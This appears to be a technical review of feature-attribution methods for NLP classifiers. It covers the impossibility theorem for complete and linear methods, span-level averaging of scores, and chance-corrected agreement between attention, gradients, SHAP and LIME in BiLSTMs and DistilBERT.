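Integrated Gradients and SHAP both avoid the flatness problem by comparing the input with a baseline, but this comparison creates another problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who tries to infer from one feature's attribution which of two behaviours the model shows when that feature changes by at most δ. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall.

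Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is defined as before, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the model's output is compared with its average output over that distribution. Linearity here means only that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. Attention and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

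The proof also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values in a continuous interval that extends beyond the range x ± δ on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the part of that interval outside x ± δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include every model that follows the chosen behaviour within x ± δ and consists of two linear pieces outside that range. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

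Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attribution can beat random guessing in the worst case. If sensitivity and specificity are the test's lowest rates of correct answers over all models with each of the two behaviours, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and a coin toss already reaches 1.

An example with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0 shows the idea of the proof. One model outputs x. Another outputs 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But a small increase in x from the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the gradients there are +1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that gradients can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the range of changes is small enough, while complete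 and linear methods cannot.

The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of models, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also test trained networks on tabular data and images, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients come close to random guessing. Simple local methods do better on some of the tabular data but not on images.

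None of those tests used text, and the theorem applies only partly to text. Embeddings are continuous, but a small change to one word's embedding rarely produces another word's. Readers of highlighted text more often want to know what would happen without the word. If "without" means replacing the word with the baseline, and the model is a sum of separate functions of each token, a method that satisfies completeness and linearity gives exactly the right answer. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its first assumption puts at least part of the baseline outside the range of changes under study. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so using spans does not avoid it.

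The theorem does not show that attribution methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of this. In fact, one step of its proof shows that such methods can agree. For any local behaviour and any number, there is a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that number, provided the methods use the same baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can therefore agree exactly on a feature without revealing whether a small increase in it would raise or lower the output.

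### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. The value function defines the model's output when only some tokens are present. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME samples.

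The choice of value function can matter a lot, as with the word "York" in "New York". One value function replaces "York" with a mask symbol, and another averages the model's output over the words likely to appear there. If the context makes "York" almost certain, the average is nearly the same as the original output, so "York" gets a score close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The two scores would differ for any model that uses the word, so the difference comes from how removal is defined.

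They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. Differences in units are easy to overlook. By default, LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once and gives them a single score, whereas attention scores each occurrence separately. They then recommend comparing the value functions and baselines, and measuring each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after all these checks.

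*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) treats gradients, ablation (removing a layer) and the size of a layer's update as measures of different quantities when scoring whole layers. It uses the network's architecture to derive a bound on how much these scores disagree. A disagreement that follows from the architecture is weak evidence about how the model handled any particular input.

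The rule is a useful warning but too strict to take literally. In a linear model, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ, several methods give feature i the same score, wᵢxᵢ: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, deletion by setting the feature to zero, and Shapley values with a zero reference. If these methods disagree by more than their numerical error, the model cannot be linear between the input and zero. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂, deletion gives each token a score of 1 and the Shapley value gives each ½, and they differ only because the tokens interact.

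A disagreement with attention does not support this inference, because it can occur even when the head's output is a linear function of the embeddings. This happens when a head always spreads its attention evenly. Every token then gets the same attention weight, while the other methods still separate the tokens by their cₜ values.

### Why averaging over a span can help

Suppose that two signals, A and B, both pick up how much a phrase mattered but differ in how they score the words inside it. A simple way to express this is to write their scores for token t as

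aₜ = s + uₜ and bₜ = s + zₜ,

where s is the same for every token in the span and for both signals, while uₜ and zₜ are specific to one signal. Let s vary from span to span, and let s, uₜ and zₜ be independent with a variance of 1. The covariance between the two signals is 1, which comes entirely from s, and each signal has a variance of 2. Their correlation over tokens is therefore ½.

Averaging m tokens leaves s unchanged but reduces the variance of each specific part to 1/m. The correlation over spans becomes

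1 / (1 + 1/m) = m/(m + 1),

which is 0.8 for spans of four tokens. More generally, if the correlation over tokens is r, then

r_m = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. The tokens in a span correspond to the questions in a test.

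The gain is smaller if a signal's specific parts are positively correlated within a span. If every pair has correlation ρ, their average over m tokens has variance (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. With ρ = 0.5 and four tokens, this variance is 0.625, so the correlation between signals is 1/1.625, or about 0.62.

| Tokens per span | Independent specific parts (ρ = 0) | Correlated specific parts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
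| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Very many | approaches 1 | approaches 0.67 |

Grouping helps most when ρ is negative, which happens if a signal tends to raise the score of one word in a phrase while lowering another's. With two-token spans and ρ = −0.5, grouping raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. Kamp and colleagues observed word preferences within phrases that could have this effect.

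Averaging over a span raises the correlation only if the signals share something that belongs to the whole span. If the part they share is instead independent from token to token, averaging shrinks it as much as the parts specific to each signal, and the correlation stays at 0.5 for spans of any length. The same happens if one groups tokens at random from different phrases. This suggests a control that compares grouping by phrase with grouping the same tokens into random sets of the same sizes. If phrases are meaningful units for the model, grouping by phrase should raise the correlation more.

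Unlike the overlap between selections, the average correlation between two sets of random scores stays at zero when tokens are averaged in groups of equal size, but individual correlations vary more. For a 24-token input, the correlation between unrelated signals has a standard deviation of about 0.21 when computed over tokens and 0.45 when computed over six four-token spans.

The part shared by both signals also isn't necessarily something the model used. *Jacobian Scopes* reports high gradient scores for some tokens near the start of the context and attributes them to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention almost regardless of their meaning. In the one-layer formula, αₜ multiplies the gradient, so a sink can raise both signals. Averaging would keep this bias and remove much of what differs between the signals, so they would agree more closely on a span that may have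 mattered little.

### When grouping leaves signals further apart or misleads

Two signals can agree on the important words and disagree on the important phrases. Consider the invented scores below.

| Signal | superb | acting | dreadful | script | Sum for "superb acting" | Sum for "dreadful script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Both signals select "superb" and "dreadful" as their top two tokens, and their correlation over the four tokens is 0.6. However, signal A scores the adjective and noun in the first phrase higher than their counterparts in the second, and signal B does the reverse. The signals therefore rank the phrases in opposite orders, whether token scores are combined by sum, mean or maximum. Grouping removes the contrast between adjectives and nouns, on which the signals agree, and leaves their disagreement about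 which phrase scores higher.

When token scores are signed, a small difference between two signals can change the sign of a span's summed score. Suppose gradient times input scores "hardly boring" as +0.50 and −0.45, while Integrated Gradients gives +0.45 and −0.50. Each token's score differs by only 0.05, but the sums are +0.05 and −0.05, so the first method would show the phrase as evidence for a positive review and the second as evidence against one. Attention would rank the phrase highly if both words had large weights. Taking absolute values before summing gives 0.95 for both gradient methods, but it also stops small random scores from canceling, so they add up in long spans.

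Summing token scores can also make unrelated signals look related, because longer spans tend to have higher sums. Suppose half of the spans have one token and half have seven, and two unrelated signals give each token an independent, non-negative score with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The average span length is 4 and its variance is 9. The covariance between the two sums is 9, all of it due to length, and each sum has a variance of 4 + 9 = 13. The correlation between the sums is therefore 9/13, or about 0.69, although the correlation over tokens is zero.

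Averaging the scores within each span brings this correlation back to zero but does not remove every effect of length. The mean of a seven-token span has a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 1 for a single token, so the highest means tend to fall on single-token spans under both signals. The two top-k selections can therefore still overlap more than random selections of spans would.

The averaging model also assumes that the span borders are independent of the scores. A method that clusters tokens by their scores, as Sun and colleagues do with token pairs, tends to put tokens with similar specific parts into the same span. In the extreme case, ρ is 1 for both signals, averaging removes nothing, and the correlation stays at 0.5. If the method computes borders separately for each signal, the two lists of spans may not match, and a correlation between them has no clear meaning. Using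 one signal's borders for both makes the spans match, but the borders still reflect the peculiarities of that signal.

Scoring each span directly avoids grouping rules, but it can make methods disagree when their token scores match. For example, if f = x₁x₂x₃, every input equals 1, and the baseline is zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each token ⅓. Summing the scores of the first two tokens gives their span ⅔ under either method. If the Shapley calculation instead adds or removes the span as a single unit, the span gets ½, the same as the remaining token. Integrated Gradients still gives ⅔, because its score for a group is always the sum over its members. Deleting the span gives 1. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state how they grouped features whenever they report attributions, since, as in this example, that choice alone can determine whether two methods agree.

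## Experiments on agreement between signals, token by token

The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction began with recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and build a hidden state for each word from its context. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer predicts from that average. Researchers often presented the attention weights as a heatmap of which words influenced the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if such heatmaps are faithful, attention should correlate with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

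### Attention and gradients in recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace measured the correlations on seven classification datasets, two question-answering datasets and SNLI. They ranked the words of each input by attention, by the absolute value of gradient times input, and by the effect of deleting each word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order, while random rankings average 50%.

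| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
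| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

The ranges cover the different classes in a dataset. The BiLSTM correlations are positive but modest, and their interpretation depends on text length. Suppose two signals agree on the top four words and their order but rank all other words at random. In a 19-word sentence, τ would average 0.39, about what Jain and Wallace measured on SST. In a 179-word review, it would average only 0.04, and the signals would have to agree on roughly the top 37 words to reach the 0.37 measured on IMDB.

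Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to τ. That noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and deletion, yet those two signals correlated much better with each other than either did with attention. The average gap was 0.2 to 0.25, and SNLI was the only exception.

The table's last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. This structure builds in some correlation between attention and gradients, as it does in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer model. But in a BiLSTM, the hidden state at one word may carry information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why attention to a hidden state is a poor guide to the importance of its word.

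### Different attention weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights of trained models without changing the hidden states. They shuffled the weights among the words of each input 100 times, and the output often barely changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing a classifier's output by more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the replacement weights highlight "was", yet the output is 0.01 with both. Positive cases in the diabetes data were an exception. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telling words decide those cases, so moving attention away from them changes the prediction.

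Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the final layer, whatever words those states represent. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

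Removing the most-attended item usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. Yet in models that apply attention to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of importance until the class changed, ranking them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In all 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order changed the class sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

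This comparison gives gradients an advantage, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates the effect of lowering that weight, which is close to what the experiment does. Attention should still do well if large weights mark the states that decide the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiments with replacement weights. They pointed out that a trained model computes its attention from the input, while Jain and Wallace had bypassed that computation and chosen new weights separately for every input. Jain and Wallace had therefore not shown that any single model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one.

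They first checked whether the models needed learned attention by training versions that spread attention evenly over all words. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data but by less than 0.01 on SST and the two news datasets. Learned attention added almost nothing to the score on 20 Newsgroups, where attention and gradients agreed least, so the low correlation there is weak evidence about models that do rely on learned attention.

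Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversarial models to match the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's version. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.41, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. Because the adversarial model has its own parameters, it may rely on different words than the original does, so its existence does not prove that the original model's attention is unfaithful.

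Wiegreffe and Pinter also fed attention weights into a simple network that sees each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The original weights therefore carry information about which words indicate the label. These scores don't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because a word can indicate the label even if a particular model doesn't use it.

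These experiments apply only indirectly to transformers. Jain and Wallace also tried the attention formula that transformers use and got similar results, but with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent or simpler encoder. Transformers mix information between words, as BiLSTMs do, so one might expect weak correlations with attention in their later layers, but the BiLSTM values do not indicate how weak. The shuffling results apply even less directly, because changing the attention in one layer of a transformer alters the input to every later layer. Serrano and Smith list self-attention and multi-head attention among the variants they did not test.

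### Rank correlations in a transformer

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended the comparison to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and repeated it for a BiLSTM. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. The other methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network), Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate Shapley values, with Grad-SHAP building on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. For each of five datasets, they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 test inputs per copy. The table gives the lowest and highest average τ across the datasets.

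| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.04–0.22 | 0.13–0.27 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.01–0.26 | 0.05–0.19 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.09–0.32 | 0.13–0.25 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.21–0.65 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25–0.87 | 0.05–0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.65–0.97 | 0.39–0.55 |
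| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.58–0.87 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22–0.81 | 0.04–0.18 |

In the BiLSTM, attention disagrees with methods that often agree with one another, especially on the two film-review datasets. In DistilBERT, almost none of the methods agree. Attention rollout correlates better with DeepLIFT than Integrated Gradients does on all five datasets, so weak correlation with other methods is no longer a reason to consider attention the unreliable signal. Replacing Integrated Gradients with attention rollout in DistilBERT would leave only about 53% to 59% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

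The weak correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is the most informative, because both are meant to estimate Shapley values. At least one of them must be inaccurate on DistilBERT, even if only in how it ranks the less important tokens.

Explanations can also have a low τ despite a similarity that readers would notice. For one film-review sentence, the average τ across all methods was 0.01, yet nearly every method highlighted the word "technically". Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods. They suggest asking people whether the explanations match their intuitions, alongside other diagnostic tests. Such judgments measure plausibility, so they cannot replace a test of what the model used.

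Rollout is one of several ways to turn a transformer's attention into token scores. Chen and colleagues scored tokens in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of media bias using last-layer attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention, then compared the scores with words that experts had marked. No method matched the experts best in every model.

### The disagreement problem in practice

Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem". Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. When asked what counts as disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs for the same feature, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest. Kendall's τ over all tokens therefore doesn't capture much of what these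 users care about.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets of tabular data, text and images, with models ranging from logistic regression to recurrent and image networks. They found that the methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. Sarpong and Commey cite a median rank correlation below 0.5 from this study, but a median over such different tasks doesn't estimate the correlation for text alone. For text, Krishna and colleagues set k to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, so two random selections of 11 words from an average sentence would share about a quarter of their words.

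In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would trust. In 86% of the responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Users have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations, so swapping one signal for another can change what they conclude.

### Letting the scores determine k

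Some disagreement comes from forcing every method to select the same number of tokens, k. In the 2023 paper that introduced agreement@k, Kamp and colleagues instead used the scores to set k separately for each method and sentence. They selected a token if it scored higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence's mean score. They changed the mean-score threshold in their later phrase study.

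The invented scores below show how this works for two signals. Both have a mean of 0.11.

| | The | tall | waiter | drops | a | tray | of | glasses | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Signal B | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

For signal A, the dynamic rule selects "waiter" and "glasses". The word "a" also scores higher than its neighbours but is below the mean, and "tall" has the third-highest score but is next to "waiter", which scores higher. For signal B, the rule selects "tall" and "glasses". With a fixed k of 3, both signals would have selected "tall", "waiter" and "glasses", a Jaccard overlap of 1. The dynamic rule can therefore lower agreement as well as raise it. Here it reduces the overlap to ⅓ because the signals peak on different words of the same phrase.

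Kamp and colleagues tested the rule on a DistilBERT model trained on SNLI, with inputs averaging 21 tokens and the same six methods as in their phrase study, none of them based on attention. With a fixed k, Partition SHAP (which removes tokens in groups) and LIME agreed most with each other. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input had among the lowest agreement. The dynamic rule brought these two methods closer to the others. Compared with always selecting one token, it raised agreement@k by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with k = 4, the average number of tokens that human annotators marked, the gains were 0.02 and 0.01. There was no gain over fixed values of k above 5.

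Chance could explain gains this small. The dynamic rule selected 7.3 tokens on average for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. Random selections of those sizes from 21 tokens have an expected agreement@k of about 0.58, compared with 0.56 for two random selections of four. The results support choosing k separately for each method over using a very small fixed k, but they do not show that the methods share more information than the k = 4 selections suggested.

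### Preferences for words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, examined whether biases in the explanation methods themselves contribute to their disagreement. They generated random 20-token sequences, of commas and full stops for example, and labelled them at random, so that no token or position could help predict the label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on this data ten times each and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. An unbiased method's top-ranked tokens would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and the available tokens. They measured the departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

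Plain gradients had the strongest position preferences in most cases. For BERT, their departure from an even spread over positions was 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three artificial datasets, while LIME's was 0.15, 0.23 and 0.24. ModernBERT's explanations tended to show weaker position preferences than BERT's and stronger preferences for particular tokens. On the sequences of commas and full stops, however, its plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the input, with a departure of 0.66. On inputs made of 18 different punctuation marks, their departure over positions was only 0.05, but they strongly favoured certain marks, with a departure of 0.56.

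An uneven spread may come from the model rather than from an error in the method. Even a model trained on random labels could respond more strongly to the first token, and a faithful method would then mark that token more often. Kamp and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the methods because different methods gave different patterns for the same models. But gradients and deletion measure different properties of a model, so their patterns could differ even if both were accurate.

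The method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread over positions in all six combinations of model and dataset, and over tokens in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that unusual explanations are more likely to be biased. But the result follows partly from the setup, because when most methods are close to an even spread, the one that differs most from them will usually be far from even. An unbiased method could be the outlier if most of the others shared a preference.

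In a more realistic task, the models had to detect whether a text described a cause and its effect. Each input contained three sentences, all with a causal statement or all without, and every group of three appeared in all six possible orders. The models had F1 scores above 0.98. Without a position preference, the top token should fall in each sentence a third of the time, but for BERT it fell in the last sentence slightly more often than that. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the departure from an even spread was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with Partition SHAP, although both methods work by removing tokens.

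Attention has position preferences too, including the attention sinks mentioned earlier. Kamp and colleagues also cite a study in which decoder-only models, which generate text, attended most to the first informative word of a span. Attention and gradients may agree in such models merely because they favour the same positions, and the correlations from BiLSTMs and DistilBERT do not show how often this happens.

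### What agreement can settle

Agreement studies can test whether two signals are interchangeable, and for full token rankings in DistilBERT the signals clearly are not. Such studies can also expose errors when two methods estimate the same quantity, as the two SHAP approximations do. But they cannot show which of two signals is better when the signals measure different things. In *Order in the Court* (2021), the workshop paper that preceded the DistilBERT study, Neely and colleagues point out that rank correlation is an objective test only if the true ranking is available.

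Some inputs may have no single correct ranking of tokens by importance. Neely and colleagues ask which of two words is more important when together they create a contradiction. If "women" in a premise conflicts with "men" in a hypothesis, one method may rank "women" first and another "men", and neither order is more correct.

Agreement between signals does not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks on which attention correlates well with other importance scores. They tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation even on these tasks.

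## Experiments on agreement between signals, phrase by phrase

Methods that choose different words may still choose the same phrases. In the 2024 study that contains the shipyard example, Kamp and colleagues found more agreement on phrases than on tokens. They did not test attention, but theirs is the most direct comparison of phrases and tokens for other signals. Most of the improvement disappears when the chance baseline uses the same selection rule as the methods.

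### Six methods on one classifier

Kamp and colleagues again used DistilBERT. They trained it on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justified each label. The model reached an F1 score of 0.89. They then explained its predictions for nearly 10,000 test inputs.

The six methods are Partition SHAP, LIME, plain gradients, gradient times input and two versions of Integrated Gradients. One version multiplies the accumulated gradient by the input, as the usual formula does. The other, labeled "Integrated Gradient" in the study, skips this step.

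A phrase counted as chosen if a method chose any of its tokens. With k = 4, the methods chose tokens from 3.5 to 3.7 phrases on average, so most of the four tokens came from different phrases. The words that people marked came from 3.3 phrases on average.

### Preferences for kinds of words

Kamp and colleagues suspected that methods disagree on tokens because they favour different kinds of words. The table gives the share of stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and of punctuation among the top four tokens. The percentages are inferred from the study's chi-squared statistics and reproduce those statistics exactly.

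| Selected by | Stop words | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 14% | 1% |
| People | 20% | 1% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 34% | 10% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 9% |
| Gradient times input | 40% | 11% |

The study puts the last three methods in one group and the others, including people, in another. The groups differed significantly in 25 of 36 comparisons on stop words, punctuation and parts of speech, and there were no significant differences within either group. The methods whose preferences resembled people's also agreed more with one another.

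The chi-squared statistics match the table only if each percentage is entered as a count out of 100. Each method had selected nearly 40,000 tokens, so the tests were far too weak. With the real counts, even the gap between plain gradients (14% stop words) and Partition SHAP (21%), which belong to the same group, would be far larger than chance could explain. The two groups do differ, but the methods within each group also differ more than the tests suggest.

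Kamp and colleagues doubt that the model uses punctuation as evidence, because an input normally has two full stops whatever its label. They suggest that some methods may detect roughly where an important word is and mark a full stop nearby. A simpler possibility is that the last three methods don't favour punctuation, while the other methods and people avoid it. Two full stops make up about 8% of an average input of 24.4 tokens, so random selections would contain nearly as much punctuation as these three methods chose.

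### The determiner and the noun

Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", to see how methods differ within a phrase. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them. Gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 (46%) of those 1,951 phrases. Kamp and colleagues conclude that one method consistently selects determiners where another selects nouns.

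The study's other figures weaken this contrast. Plain gradients selected 57% of the words in these phrases, or 1.14 per phrase, so the count of 1,951 nouns must include phrases in which they selected both words. Gradient times input selected 60%, or 1.20 per phrase. If its 899 determiners were counted in the same way, it selected the determiner in about 46% of the phrases and the noun in about 74%, still choosing the noun more often but much less consistently than plain gradients did.

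On this reading, gradient times input selected the determiner alone in about a quarter of the phrases. The two methods therefore chose entirely different words in at most about 500 phrases, or one for every 20 inputs. The sample also includes only phrases that both methods, as well as Partition SHAP and LIME, had selected, so it cannot show how often methods agree on phrases.

Later work by Kamp and colleagues on random sequences gives some idea of whether such preferences come from the methods themselves. In one dataset, the sequences contained only "table", "the" and full stops. In BERT, the top-ranked tokens were spread almost evenly over the three, with departures from an even spread of 0.04 for plain gradients and 0.02 for gradient times input. In ModernBERT, the departures were 0.30 and 0.16. Plain gradients therefore do not always favour nouns, and the preference for nouns in the phrase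 study may come largely from what DistilBERT learned about the task.

### From 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases

Kamp and colleagues measured agreement@k, where 0.5 means no overlap. They used the dynamic rule from their earlier study, which selects tokens that score above both neighbours and above the mean. In that study, they had noted that the rule picks out isolated words, whereas people tend to group words into phrases.

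Averaged over all 15 pairs of methods, agreement was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. The random baselines were 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. Agreement therefore exceeded chance by 0.07 on tokens and 0.12 on phrases, which Kamp and colleagues count in favour of phrases.

But those baselines assume k = 4, whereas the dynamic rule selected 5.7 tokens on average and spread them over more phrases, because it never selects two neighbouring tokens. The study's shuffled-score baseline accounts for this, and averages 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases over the six methods. Agreement exceeds this baseline by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases.

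Using the dynamic rule instead of a fixed k = 4 raised phrase agreement by 0 to 0.07 for the nine pairs that include gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, and changed it by at most 0.01 for the other six pairs. The average phrase agreement at k = 4 must therefore have been between 0.64 and 0.69.

For this comparison, the phrase baseline of 0.57 is slightly too low, because it is based on drawing phrases at random instead of drawing tokens and then finding their phrases. For a 24-token input with eight phrases of one token, five of two and two of three, drawing four tokens at random and then grouping them gives a chance agreement of about 0.59. The corrected phrase agreement at k = 4 would then be between 0.13 and 0.25. If token agreement at k = 4 was also about 0.61, its corrected value would be 0.13. So using phrases may have helped with k fixed at 4, but the published figures don't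 show whether it did.

### Correcting each method for chance

For each method, the study reports the shuffled baseline and its agreement with the method that matched it best. The corrected values in the table below were calculated for this report by applying the chance correction to the study's figures. Because those figures are rounded to two decimals, the corrected values could be off by up to about 0.03.

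| Method | Tokens: chance, best agreement | Tokens, corrected | Phrases: chance, best agreement | Phrases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.56, 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.64, 0.82 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.57, 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.65, 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Plain gradients | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.64, 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.03 |
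| Integrated Gradients | 0.60, 0.59 | −0.03 | 0.69, 0.68 | −0.03 |

Every method agrees better on phrases than on tokens before the scores are corrected for chance, but none clearly does afterward. Partition SHAP's best score rises from 0.78 on tokens to 0.82 on phrases, but its chance level also rises, from 0.56 to 0.64, so both scores are halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The method that matched Partition SHAP least was at the chance level on both tokens and phrases.

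Kamp and colleagues call gradient times input and Integrated Gradients unreliable because they often fail to beat this baseline. But the baseline is somewhat unfair to them because it compares each method with a shuffled copy of itself, which selects about as many tokens. Integrated Gradients selected the most tokens of the six methods, so its chance agreement with the others is lower than the baseline implies. Averaging its token baseline with Partition SHAP's gives 0.58 instead of 0.60. Integrated Gradients agreed with other methods at 0.58 to 0.59, which is about the level expected by chance, not below it.

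### Ignoring negative scores

Negative scores are one reason Integrated Gradients selected so many tokens. Suppose six tokens have scores of 0.5, −0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The mean is −0.05, so the dynamic rule selects all three positive tokens, including the one at 0.1. If the rule used the mean of only the positive scores, 0.3, it would select only the token at 0.5.

Kamp and colleagues recommend this stricter threshold. With it, every method selects close to four words, the average number that people marked, and no method's agreement falls below its baseline. The table repeats the correction with the results in the study's appendix.

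| Method | Average tokens selected, old and new threshold | Best agreement on tokens, corrected | Best agreement on phrases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5, 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 5.3, 3.6 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradients | 4.6, 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 5.7, 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 6.8, 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.3, 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

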